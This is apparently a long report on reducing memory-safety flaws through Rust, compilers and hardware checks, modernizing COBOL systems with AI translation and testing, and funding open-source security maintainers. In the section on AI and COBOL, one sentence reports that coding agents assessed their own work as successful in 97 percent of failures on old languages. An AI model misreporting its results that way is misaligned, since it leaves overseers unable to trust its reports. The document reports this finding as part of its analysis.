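| As many as before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
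| Half as many | 568 | 509 | 647 | 543 |
| None | 135 | 18 | 294 | 87 |

Halving the new flaws eventually halves the total, and most of the improvement comes in the first five years. In Google's simulation, which assumed a ten-year changeover, memory flaws dropped significantly even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

The half-life also affects where to spend money. If new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, writing a new line safely prevents 7.4 times as many flaws as rewriting an old one. Somebody also has to write the new line anyway, whereas rewriting the old one is extra work.

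### Are the old flaws really gone?

In 2026 AI systems found flaws that had been in widely used code for many years. A few such finds are consistent with the half-life. If programmers put 1,000 flaws into a program in 2006, seven or eight would remain today with an average lifetime of 4.1 years, and probably none with an average of 2.5 years. But thousands of programs are that old, so some twenty-year-old flaws should still exist.

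The bigger difficulty is that only flaws somebody found have recorded lifetimes, so the average is too short by an unknown amount. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 flaws are easy to find and last 2.5 years on average, while the other 100 are hard to find and last 25. After ten years, about 16 easy ones and 67 hard ones are left, or 83 in all, instead of the 18 that the simple formula predicts. For most of that time the program seems to follow Google's curve, because nearly all the reported flaws are easy ones. If a tool that is good at finding hard flaws then arrives, people will find many of them in code that seemed finished.

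I think something like this has happened, though nobody can yet say how large the hard group was. Counts of reported flaws certainly depend on how hard people look. Android's bulletins averaged about 20 flaws a month from 2019 to 2022, and the November 2026 update fixed more than 200, according to Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. (That total doesn't show how many were memory errors or how old the code was.)

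Line for line, old C is probably still safer than new C, since the easy mistakes have gone, but new Rust is much safer than either. At Google's rates, five-year-old C would have between 135 and 290 memory flaws per million lines, compared with 0.2 for new Rust. There is also usually far more old code than new. If a program has nine million old lines and one million new ones, all in C, the old part holds more flaws in total, even if flaws decline with age as fast as Google thinks. An attacker needs only one of them, and searching the old part used to take a lot of work.

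The advice about new code still holds, because it stops the total from growing again. The advice to leave old code alone is weaker than it was in 2024. The old code most worth changing is the code that reads files or messages from strangers. Chromium has already replaced its readers for web fonts, JSON data and one common image format with Rust versions.

### What to do with the code that stays

Anyone with a large body of old C can translate it, rebuild it with a compiler that adds checks, or run it on hardware that does the checking.

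DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, runs a program called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) that funds research into automatic translation with both AI and older methods. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes that a nonprofit use such tools to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030 for $100 million. The nonprofit would choose libraries that many programs depend on and few people maintain, then help their maintainers and users switch.

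That is a dollar a line, which is very cheap. The plan calls for tens of staff, and according to it, human review now takes longer than translation. Fifty people working for five years would each have to approve about 400,000 lines a year, or 1,800 every working day. Nobody reads code carefully at that speed, so the plan depends on automatic tests that compare the old and new versions. AI systems have become much better at this kind of work since 2025, but IFP itself warns that even extensive tests may not prove two programs behave the same way.

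IFP expects the work to save about $2 billion. It assumes that 70 percent of flaws are memory errors, that fixing one costs $3,000, and that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of them at an average cost of $4.8 million. Each memory flaw then costs 3,000 + 0.005 × 4,800,000 = $27,000. The saving reaches $2 billion only if the old libraries have about one flaw of any kind per thousand lines, roughly the rate Google gives for parts of Android's C and C++. But if flaws become rarer with age at the rates in the table, ten-year-old code has 12 to 55 times fewer, and the saving drops to between $35 million and $160 million. The project might then not pay for itself. People who recommend both leaving old code alone and translating it all are making opposite assumptions about how many flaws it contains. The 2026 finds support IFP's assumption, at least for code that attackers can reach.

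Translating a library into Rust can also introduce new mistakes in logic, such as a wrong permission check, which Rust doesn't prevent. Years of use may have removed most of these from the old version. If the volunteer who maintains the library doesn't know Rust, the project gets a safer program but loses the only person who understood the code.

Fil-C, by contrast, is a compiler that rebuilds existing C programs with checks on every use of memory, so an overflow stops the program instead of corrupting it. The owner needs to change little code and can keep using C. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026), a talk by a Google engineer who works on memory safety, quotes two outside estimates that the rebuilt programs use one to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. A program that now needs 2 gigabytes would need 6 to 12. That may be fine for a small tool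 that opens email attachments, but it would probably be too much for a phone or a busy database.

Google has got part of the benefit with much less work. It switched on length checks in the standard C++ library, the set of tools that most C++ programs use, across hundreds of millions of lines of code. According to wrocpp, programs ran 0.3 percent slower and the checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs. The checks don't prevent use-after-free bugs. For those, Chrome uses a special pointer that delays the reuse of freed memory, and Google reports that it cut these bugs by 57 percent.

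Arm's memory tagging is the hardware protection closest to ordinary users. The processor gives each small piece of memory one of 16 tags and gives the same tag to addresses that may use it. If the tags don't match, the program stops. With only 16 tags, a stray address can still match by chance. CHERI, a design developed at the University of Cambridge, is stricter. It attaches limits to each address, and the processor blocks any access outside them.

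| Method | What it stops | Cost | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation to Rust | Nearly all memory errors | About $1 a line, by IFP's estimate | Research under TRACTOR; the Great Refactor is a proposal |
| Fil-C | Overflows and use-after-free | 1 to 4 times the processor cycles, 3 to 6 times the memory | A working compiler |
| Length checks in the C++ library | Many overflows | 0.3 percent in speed at Google | In use at Google, and in the 2026 C++ standard |
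| Arm memory tagging | Most overflows and use-after-free | A new device | On by default for system services on Google's Pixel 8 and later phones |
| CHERI | Overflows; use-after-free only at a heavy cost so far | New processors | Mostly research |

The CHERI Alliance, which promotes the design, says new languages and other traditional software methods can't solve memory safety. Android's results make that hard to believe for new code, but the claim is more reasonable for old code that nobody can change. Rebert sees CHERI's main value in that old code and in operating systems and other programs where, even after a large-scale rewrite, some C will remain or a language can't enforce the rules.

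Rebert guessed that the whole change might take until 2060, or until 2035 if AI makes it 10 to 100 times faster. Anyone choosing among these methods today should probably turn on the library checks first, since they add almost no overhead, and save translation for the parts most exposed to attack.

### A date for plans

Engineers have known for more than half a century that attackers could exploit memory errors, according to *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, which Lord wrote as an adviser at CISA. In December 2023, agencies from five countries used CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* to ask software companies to publish plans for eliminating these errors. The request had no deadline until October 2024, when CISA and the FBI gave companies until 1 January 2026.

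For existing products, the agencies wanted only a published plan, though some headlines described this as a deadline for giving up C, among them TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*. CISA and the FBI's revised *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) says that the plan should lead to a significant reduction in memory flaws, starting with exposed or sensitive code, and that the company should make a reasonable effort to follow it. Products that will lose support before 2030 don't need a plan. The guidance is voluntary.

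CISA doesn't check or count the plans, so there is no total. Adobe and F5, a network equipment maker, have each published one. Adobe says it will use the memory-safe languages Rust and Swift for new safety-critical components and rewrite or isolate riskier old ones, but it gives no dates. F5 describes steadily reducing the high-risk unsafe code in its products. Customers can't easily tell from such plans whether a company is ahead of or behind its competitors.

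In August 2026, eight months after the date, CISA was still asking vendors to publish roadmaps for getting rid of common types of flaw. Zorz writes that too many vendors have moved too slowly. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord ran CISA's campaign for safer products and helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a broader pledge. *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they have left and started their own organization.

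A company lost nothing by ignoring the date, a weakness the federal IPv6 targets shared. Companies were also asked for a document, which they could publish without changing any code. Government buyers could add pressure by preferring products with fewer unsafe parts, as IFP recommends, but they would first need an agreed way to judge products. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, a 2025 article by 21 authors in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that standards are the essential next step.

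### What kept the teams going

Google's programmers also had a reason unrelated to attackers to keep writing new code in Rust. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own programmers, many of whom work in both languages. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Medium and large Rust changes were rolled back, or withdrawn after being merged because something broke, about a quarter as often. Rollbacks can delay other teams and lead to an investigation, so programmers notice the difference quickly.

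The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. People who choose Rust may be more motivated or more careful, and a new component is easier to get right than a change to complicated old code. Google was also evaluating its own policy. But the gap in revisions has been steady since 2023, and review times improved as the team gained experience.

Unlike an ordinary security repair, writing new code in Rust helps a team even if nobody ever attacks, because reviews are faster and there are fewer rollbacks. The whole benefit goes to the team that did the work. Early adopters of IPv6 depended on others, but a programmer can write one Rust component, connect it to the old C++ and ship it in the next release.

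Managers also had to make the decision only once. After a team adopts a safe language for new components, developers have to justify using C++. The Y2K rule against buying faulty systems worked much the same way. An organizer can copy this by choosing a default, paying for training and for connecting new code to old, and measuring rollbacks and review times so that the next team has a reason to join.

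Writing new code in a memory-safe language does little for software that rarely changes. If a C library of 50,000 lines gets 200 new lines a year, all in Rust, it will still be about 95 percent C in 2040. Its maintainer, who reviews perhaps one change a month, will also gain little from faster reviews.

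## Decide what to replace, translate or keep, as with COBOL

Many COBOL systems also rarely change. Banks and governments have run some of them for fifty years, and the programs still give the right answers. Their owners have to decide whether to keep, translate or replace them, but no fixed failure date forces the decision.

### What COBOL is and how much of it exists

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) dates from 1959, and its designers wanted business people to be able to read it. This invented rule could come from a benefits program:

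```cobol
IF WEEKS-PAID > 26 AND COUNTY-CODE NOT = 07
    MOVE ZERO TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT
END-IF
```

A COBOL program might stop a person's benefit after 26 weeks, except in county 07. Most people can work out that rule from the code. But the programmer who wrote it in 1983 may be the only person who knows why county 07 is an exception, and whether the law behind the exception is still in force.

Most of the important COBOL programs run on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions reliably. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (2026) cites IBM's claim that COBOL supports more than 40 percent of online banking systems and 95 percent of cash machine transactions. IBM makes mainframes, so it benefits from figures like these.

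Estimates of the total amount of COBOL are weaker still. The highest, 775 to 850 billion lines, comes from *How much COBOL is really out there?*, a survey commissioned by Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools. The researchers took the answers of 1,104 people in 49 countries, adjusted them for how sure people were, and weighted them using Micro Focus's own estimates of market size. Earlier estimates were 200 to 300 billion, according to IT Jungle (2022). A Slashdot post traces the older figure to a 1997 survey of 421 companies, scaled up to the whole world.

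Ganssle (2008), in *A Trillion Lines of Code?*, tested a similar figure with arithmetic. Writing 240 billion lines by 1997 would have taken 600,000 programmers, each finishing 10,000 lines a year for 40 years. At that rate, the Micro Focus figure would have taken more than a million programmers working from 1959 to 2022. Copied and automatically generated code could account for some of these lines, but nobody really knows the total. Someone planning a replacement needs only the number of lines in their own organization, which they can count.

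### What makes an old system dangerous

The danger in COBOL systems comes from old equipment and the loss of people who understand the programs. The language itself is not especially insecure. It got a new standard in 2023, according to Hackaday's *Porting COBOL Code and the Trouble With Ditching Domain Specific Languages* (2025), and IBM still sells new mainframes that run it.

In *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), GAO reviewed 69 old federal systems and picked the 11 most in need of modernization. Eight of the 11 used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven were running with known vulnerabilities. The Environmental Protection Agency cannot fix the vulnerabilities in its system without modernizing it, because the manufacturers no longer support the hardware.

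According to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down*, many companies don't know exactly how their systems run because programmers wrote the business rules into the code decades ago. The Dutch researcher Jurgen Vinju told Computer Weekly that migrating away from COBOL requires a good understanding of the current system, which organizations often lack.

Old systems can also be slow to change in an emergency. In spring 2020, new US unemployment claims rose from about 200,000 a week to more than 6 million, while Congress changed who could claim and how much they got. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. The economist Michael Navarrete later estimated that card spending fell by about 2.8 percentage points more in states that processed claims with COBOL, because benefits arrived later, though those states may have differed in other ways. Florida, which had replaced its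 system in 2013 for about $77 million, still had some of the worst delays in the country.

### Six choices, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

An owner can keep the system, write down what it does and train new people. In RedMonk's *Bob for IBM Z* (2026), an interview that IBM sponsored, IBM's Rich Larin says that a searchable record of experts' knowledge can cut new programmers' training from years to months.

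The owner can also put a modern website in front, which passes each request to the old programs. This workaround is popular because customers see an improvement and nobody has to change the COBOL. Moving the same programs to newer or rented computers deals with unsupported equipment, but the owner still needs people who know COBOL.

Translation converts the programs to a language such as Java without changing their behavior. A rewrite creates new programs based on what the organization needs today. Buying a package means adopting a vendor's standard product and changing the organization's work to fit it.

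| Choice | Cost | Main risk | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and document | Salaries and training every year | The last experts leave before anyone has recorded what they know | Nothing to undo |
| New interface in front | Fairly low | More and more services come to depend on the old programs | Easy |
| New hardware | Moderate | Small differences between machines, such as whether digits sort before letters | Possible while the old machine still runs |
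| Translate | Moderate to high, much of it for testing | Wrong results that nobody notices | Possible while both versions process the same data |
| Rewrite | High | Forgotten rules, delay or abandonment | Hard once people rely on new features |
| Buy a package | High | A poor fit with how the organization works | Hardest, because data and working methods have both changed |

Owners can combine replacing, translating and keeping code. *COBOL still runs critical business systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a market moving towards gradual modernization instead of wholesale replacement. The sensible first step is usually to document the system and write tests for it, since the owner will need both whatever they choose next.

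### How replacements have turned out

Agencies have modernized three of the ten systems on GAO's 2019 list, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop. Of the other seven, agencies expected to finish four within a few years and two in five years or more.

Planning has improved little. By GAO's standard, a complete plan only has to give milestones, describe the work and explain what will happen to the old system. GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* reported that two of the ten agencies had complete plans in 2019. The number was still two in 2021. In the 2025 review, three of the 11 systems had complete plans, with completion dates from September 2026 to December 2028. Seven others were being modernized without a complete plan.

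The Individual Master File, the US tax agency's main database of individual taxpayers, dates from the 1960s and shows how far a replacement date can slip. The IRS began one replacement around 2000, gave up on it and began another about nine years later. It was aiming to finish by 2030, but GAO reported in January 2023 that the agency had suspended two essential parts of the work and no longer knew when it would finish. The file was not replaced while Koskinen, the former Y2K chief, ran the IRS from 2013 to 2017. GAO's 2025 review covers two Treasury systems without naming them. Both are written in COBOL and an even older kind of code, and neither had a full set of milestones.

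Some replacements do get finished. Medicare converted the programs that calculate its payments from COBOL to Java by January 2022. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2008 that it would spend A$580 million to replace its central COBOL system with a package from the German company SAP. It moved accounts over one group at a time and finished after five years, at a cost of more than A$1 billion.

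TSB, a British bank with about 5 million customers, tried to move nearly all of them to a new computer system in one weekend in April 2018. It had been renting its old systems from its former owner, Lloyds, and its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had built the replacement. The customers' data arrived intact, but the new system did not work properly, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. TSB took until December to return to normal, and the failure cost it £330 million that year. In 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million.

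An independent review found that TSB had chosen the date before it knew how much work there was, and had tested only one of its two data centers under heavy use. An imposed date can do harm if nobody is willing to move it when testing is incomplete.

### One step or five

The two banks differed in too many ways for a comparison to prove that gradual replacement is better, but an example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. A benefits agency runs an old system that costs $10 million a year. It can replace everything at once or in five stages. Replacing it in stages costs more in total because the agency has to build temporary links between the old and new parts.

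| | One step | Five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | $100 million | $25 million a stage |
| Time | 4 years | 1.2 years a stage |
| Chance that an attempt fails | 30 percent | 10 percent a stage |
| Extra damage from a failure | $50 million | $5 million |
| Total cost if nothing fails | $140 million | $185 million |
| Total cost after one failure | $330 million | $227 million |
| Average total cost | $221 million | $208 million |

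The totals include running the old system until the work is done, and assume that the agency repeats any failed attempt from the beginning. With a cost per attempt of C, extra damage D and a chance of failure p, the average total is

(C + p × D) / (1 − p)

For the one-step plan, C is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140, so the average cost is (140 + 0.3 × 50) / 0.7, or $221 million. Each of the five stages costs an average of (37 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.9, or $41.7 million, for a total of about $208 million.

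The chance that at least one of the five stages fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, compared with 30 percent for the single step, but each failure in the staged plan is much smaller. On average the staged plan saves only $13 million, and the single step would be cheaper if the agency could get its chance of failure below about 26 percent.

The stages also have to be separable. If every part of the old system reads and writes the same files, the temporary links may cost more than the $25 million they add here. An agency that can't separate the parts could still move a few customers first. Doing so at TSB would have revealed the problem at a fraction of the cost.

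### Why each manager waits

Nextgov's *GAO* (2021) reports that agencies with incomplete plans mostly blamed a lack of resources, including budget and leadership. GAO accepted that leaders change but told agencies to prioritize the funding. Money is tight because agencies spend about 80 percent of more than $100 billion a year in IT spending on running and maintaining existing systems. But even a well-funded manager has a good reason to wait.

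Suppose the old system has a 2 percent chance each year of a disastrous failure, while a one-step replacement has the same 30 percent chance of failure as before. A manager who stays four years and leaves the system alone faces an 8 percent chance of disaster. A manager who replaces it faces a 30 percent chance of failure, and a successor gets most of the benefit. But if five managers in a row leave the system alone, the organization faces a 33 percent chance of disaster over those twenty years and still has the old system at the end. The yearly risk will probably also rise as the people who understand the system retire.

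The blame is just as uneven. TSB's chief executive left within five months of the failed move, and a regulator later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 personally. Managers who leave a working system alone are rarely penalized. Managers also know how risky the work is. GAO examined 16 critical federal projects, most of them to replace or modernize old systems, and found many at high risk of security problems, technical trouble or budget overruns.

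Stages help here too, since a manager can finish at least one before moving on, and can show it to whoever controls the budget.

### What AI tools can do with COBOL

Several companies now sell AI tools that read, document and translate COBOL, including Amazon (Whiting, 2026, *Pegasystems-AWS Alliance Targets Legacy Code Conversion, Business Transformation*) and IBM. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* argues that understanding what the code does was always the most expensive step, and that AI can now do much of that work.

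Omer Rosenbaum's company Swimm tested that on two real Medicare programs, after removing the explanatory comments. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* reports that Claude Code mentioned 69 to 86 percent of the named blocks of code in a program of 4,692 lines, but only 24 to 35 percent in one of 18,835 lines. In three attempts it never extracted a rule from the larger program's main payment calculation. It also got some dollar limits slightly wrong, giving $1,300 for $1,288, which a reviewer could easily miss. Swimm sells a competing method, and the model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several versions old. In a January 2026 benchmark of 200 real COBOL programs, Kalmantic scored general-purpose models at 86 to 90 percent for documenting them.

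Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) is the best outside test of AI translation. Each AI model had to rewrite 30 modern programs and ten COBOL programs in another language, and Vals AI checked the results with tests the model had never seen. The highest overall score in October 2026 was 69.8 percent. The COBOL programs make up a quarter of the score, so their results can be calculated from the published averages. By that calculation, at least 20 models scored almost exactly 70 percent on COBOL, and several others scored 60.

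Most likely, each translation passed either nearly all of its tests or nearly none, and every model failed on the same three programs. These 20 models include one of the most expensive and one that cost about a dollar per program, so the tests for those three programs may have been faulty. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with one that has revised tests. If the original tests were faulty, cheap AI can already translate small COBOL programs almost perfectly.

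However, the programs in that benchmark were either open-source or written for it. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), a proposal for generating realistic COBOL, notes that programs like those companies run are rarely public, so nobody can rigorously compare the tools on them.

### Translation gets cheaper, and testing remains

American Express has tested translation on something closer to a real system, a confidential program of 33,429 lines. A tool translated it into Java, and *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) compares what the two versions did with inputs proposed by AI agents. The tests exposed 61 defects in the Java. After the team fixed them, the versions matched on all 849 tests, which together take about 12 minutes to run.

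The team then checked the tests by planting 450 defects in the Java code, one at a time. The tests caught 214 of them, or 47.6 percent.

| Planted defect, in code that the tests reached | Caught |
|---|---|
| A record the program no longer saves | 43 of 43 |
| A condition reversed | 39 of 42 |
| "And" swapped with "or" | 13 of 45 |
| Wrong rounding or precision | 0 of 35 |

The team examined 32 of the missed defects. Six did not change what the program did, and the other 26 would have shown up only with inputs that the tests lacked. The tests also left out runs that end in an error.

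Translating a bank's COBOL program can change how it rounds interest. Unless the program specifies rounding, COBOL drops any digits that don't fit, so it records interest of $2.678 as $2.67. A translation that rounds to the nearest cent records $2.68. Across ten million accounts, about half would get a cent too much, which would cost the bank $50,000 every time it pays interest, and no single customer is likely to complain.

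If testing takes more than half of the money, as GAO thought it might in Y2K, free translation would cut the total cost by less than half. AI also makes testing cheaper, since agents helped produce those 849 tests, but it can't easily supply the missing knowledge of which results are correct. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), which describes how IBM checks its own translator, explains that expert review of translations takes too much time to do on a large scale, particularly for old languages.

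AI agents are also poor at judging their own work. *Legacy-Bench*, from Factory, a company that sells coding agents, found that in 97 percent of failures on old programming languages, the agent had assessed its work as successful.

As translation gets easier, much of the difficulty therefore shifts to testing. An owner should first use the old system to build a good collection of real inputs with their correct outputs, because only that system can produce one in quantity. The collection is worth more than code that a machine can regenerate in a few hours.

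*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from American Express, recommends copying the old behavior exactly, including unintended behavior that other people now rely on, and improving the program only after people trust the copy. Organizations often have to run both versions side by side until they are confident enough to switch. For a bank or a tax agency, that period should include at least one year-end, because some rules run only then. Until it switches, the organization has to keep the old system and somebody who understands it.

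## Pay for the work and keep attention on it

Testing old systems, training programmers in new languages and installing patches all require salaries every year, with no end date. Y2K managers could promise Congress that the spending would end, but the organizer of an open-ended repair has to ask for money again each year, when usually the only result to report is that nothing went wrong.

### What five quiet years prove

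Suppose a company spends $600,000 a year on a security team that cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 10 percent to 4. A break-in would cost $20 million, so the team saves an average of 0.06 × $20 million, or $1.2 million a year, twice what it costs.

If a finance director closes the team, the company still has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of going five years without a serious break-in, so the decision will probably seem right. With the team, the chance is 82 percent. Five quiet years are only 1.4 times as likely with the team as without it, so they are weak evidence that the company needs it.

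Earl Matthews, a retired US Air Force general, thinks something like this followed Y2K. Matthews, in *Incoming*, describes a "huge decline" in spending on information technology and a return to looser management. (The dot-com crash came at about the same time and probably explains part of the drop.)

### Voters reward relief

Elected officials have a further reason to neglect prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party did better in the presidential vote where the federal government had spent more on disasters in the three years before the election. They used data from nearly all of the 3,141 US counties from 1988 to 2004, comparing each county with itself over time and controlling for national swings.

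Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defenses, had no significant effect on the vote, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

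Yet preparedness was the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar saved $7.37 within four years, and about $15 in the long run. Given the margin of error in the 0.105 percent, the four-year saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. Additional spending might also save less per dollar, since governments may already have done the most urgent projects.

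Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as money for farmers who had lost crops, but did not measurably reward clearing debris for a whole town. They may just like receiving payments. If so, repairing shared software is even less promising politically, because it helps everyone slightly without paying them.

Other researchers are more hopeful. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who think legislators underestimate support for preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino traced opposition to a lack of information about the advantages of preparedness, not inexperience with disasters. All these findings can be true because a voter may favor flood defenses without knowing who paid for them. An organizer can at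 least supply the missing information by showing what happened to similar organizations that put off the repair. Medicare claims dated 1900 served this purpose for Y2K.

### Near misses and fading memories

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that an attack that almost succeeds often weakens an organizer's case for repairs. When only luck prevents a failure, managers count the event as a success and feel safer.

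Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more careful.

Suppose an intruder spends a weekend in a hospital's network and loses access only because an employee happens to change a stolen password. A report headed "no patient data lost" will reassure the board. Reporting that only a chance password change protected the records will probably do more to get the flaw fixed. The research dealt with hazards such as hurricanes, so applying it to computer networks is a reasonable guess.

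Even real disasters hold people's attention for only a few years. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases across the United States through 643 major floods. Purchases in flooded communities peaked at 9 percent above normal and were back to normal after nine years. The price had barely changed, and Gallagher assumes that the risk hadn't either. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area, purchases rose about a third as much.

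Some residents may have forgotten the flood, and others had moved away. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason. Memory of a break-in probably fades the same way at a company whose security staff change jobs every few years.

Gallagher suggests selling multi-year or automatically renewing policies right after a flood, while people still want them. (Many homeowners paid 30 to 40 percent more than their expected losses, so extra insurance was not necessarily a good deal.) An organizer can likewise ask for a five-year budget in the months after an incident instead of a large sum for one year. Asking soon matters because interest can fade. Petkov and Ortega (2025) found in *Learning from experience* that after one large storm, the rise in insurance inside the official flood zone disappeared within three years. It lasted in the surrounding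 area, perhaps because people there had learned something new about their risk.

### The people who do the repairs

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Apple has shipped it with every Mac system since September 2001, without ever sponsoring the project or becoming a customer, as Stenberg, in *curl 8.23.0*, points out. Daniel Stenberg leads the project, and the core team, which also judges security reports, has six members who receive no pay for the role.

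AI has greatly increased the number of such reports. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, used to get six or seven a month. The OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress testing open source* counts over 30 between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, up from three in the same weeks a year earlier. Somebody has to read each one, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist.

In June 2026, after four months of what he called huge pressure, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the curl team would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Customers with paid support contracts would still get help. A commenter in the forum thread *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026) called this a terrible idea because attackers now knew two weeks ahead that July was a good month to look for flaws.

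No emergency followed. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to work they had neglected. One person emailed a vulnerability report, which Stenberg ignored. It was still unknown whether attackers had gained anything, though he would be surprised if they had.

The break let the maintainers rest but did not reduce their work. The feared surge of saved-up reports didn't come in August. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week, one of which described a real flaw, of low severity. But by early September the team had an "extensive queue", most of it from the security firm Aisle, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, says the team had to stop assessing reports for a few days to get a release out. The October release fixed 24 flaws, including the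 first since 2023 that the team rated high severity.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js and many other JavaScript projects, followed curl's example. Its security group, which assigns official identification numbers to flaws, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October. According to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026), unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software. The group watched for emergencies during the break and saw none, and reports ran slightly below the usual level. It published no flaws in that time, but the 34 it had already published in September were a monthly record. By 25 October it had published 146 for the year, compared with three in all of 2025.

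Both breaks were short compared with the usual 90-day deadline for repairing a flaw. Someone who wanted to report a curl flaw on 1 July would have had to wait 33 days, and if the deadline had been counted from 1 July, the team would still have had 57 days to fix it. A flaw that attackers are already using can't wait a month, so the emergency watch and the exception for paying customers mattered.

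Two quiet breaks don't show that a third will be quiet. In the week of 20 October, two weeks after the OpenJS group returned, Node.js had to fix a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on a server, and PHP and the software platform GitLab also had critical flaws. Gascón was among the people writing patches. If this had happened in late September, some of them would have had to come back from their break. The group's next break runs from 18 December to 4 January, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *Security Policy* (2026).

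### Who pays, and for how long

| Kind of money | Example | Size | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time appropriation | Emergency money for Y2K | $3.35 billion | Until the job ended |
| National public fund | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | Over €24.6 million for more than 60 projects | As long as the federal budget includes it |
| Multi-year public fund | Proposed EU Sovereign Tech Fund | At least €350 million | Seven years |
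| Industry grant | Alpha-Omega's support for Node.js in 2022 | $300,000 | To the end of that year, with further support later |
| Company sponsorship | Two of curl's sponsors | $1,000 a month each | Until the sponsor stops |

A one-time appropriation suits a job that ends, such as building a tool, compiling an inventory or rewriting software. A project that uses it to hire a maintainer has to find money for the salary the following year.

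Public funds last longer and can pay for dull work that no customer would buy. The German figure comes from *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026) and averages roughly €400,000 a project. But when the Sovereign Tech Fund was about to become an agency, it had received 500 applications for €114 million and provided only €23.5 million, according to heise online's *More than funding*. A fund also depends on politicians who, if Healy and Malhotra are right, gain little by paying for prevention.

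OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) proposes an EU fund that would provide about €50 million a year. Because the money would be committed for seven years, projects could hire employees instead of contractors. The European Commission says an existing EU program, Next Generation Internet, has spent about €190 million on more than 1,700 projects since 2018. That program is a poor model for maintenance because it spent about €110,000 per project and was designed to develop new technology.

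Industry money arrives faster, and the companies that profit from free software are the obvious ones to ask. Alpha-Omega, an industry-backed security project, made its first grant to Node.js (Behlendorf and Bender Ginn, 2022). OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Annual Report 2025* credits Alpha-Omega's later funding with security assessments of six projects, among other work, but that count doesn't show whether break-ins became rarer. Funders can also leave. Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties* says the project has stopped paying people who report flaws and will reconsider if it gets dedicated funding. In September 2026, the OpenJS Foundation launched a new industry-backed program that includes such payments.

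Sponsorship of single projects is usually much smaller. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* thanked two companies for giving curl $1,000 a month each. The combined $24,000 a year is far less than a full-time programmer costs, and curl spends its donations on things like conferences, services and hardware.

A project can also sell services, as curl does with support contracts and older versions that include all the security fixes. The July break was an unplanned test of demand, because a contract was the only way to get a flaw looked at. No new customers signed up. Stenberg concluded that companies weren't worried, but they may also have expected him to help everyone if something terrible happened, which is the free riding Varian describes. Selling fixes for old versions also leaves a hospital exposed if it can neither upgrade nor pay.

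Paying a maintainer is the most direct way to help. According to Alpha-Omega, the OpenJS Foundation is funding a security engineer for Node.js to deal with AI-generated reports, and chose Gascón, who was already doing most of the work. But volunteers may leave the unpleasant jobs to the one paid person, and the project would then be worse off when the grant ends.

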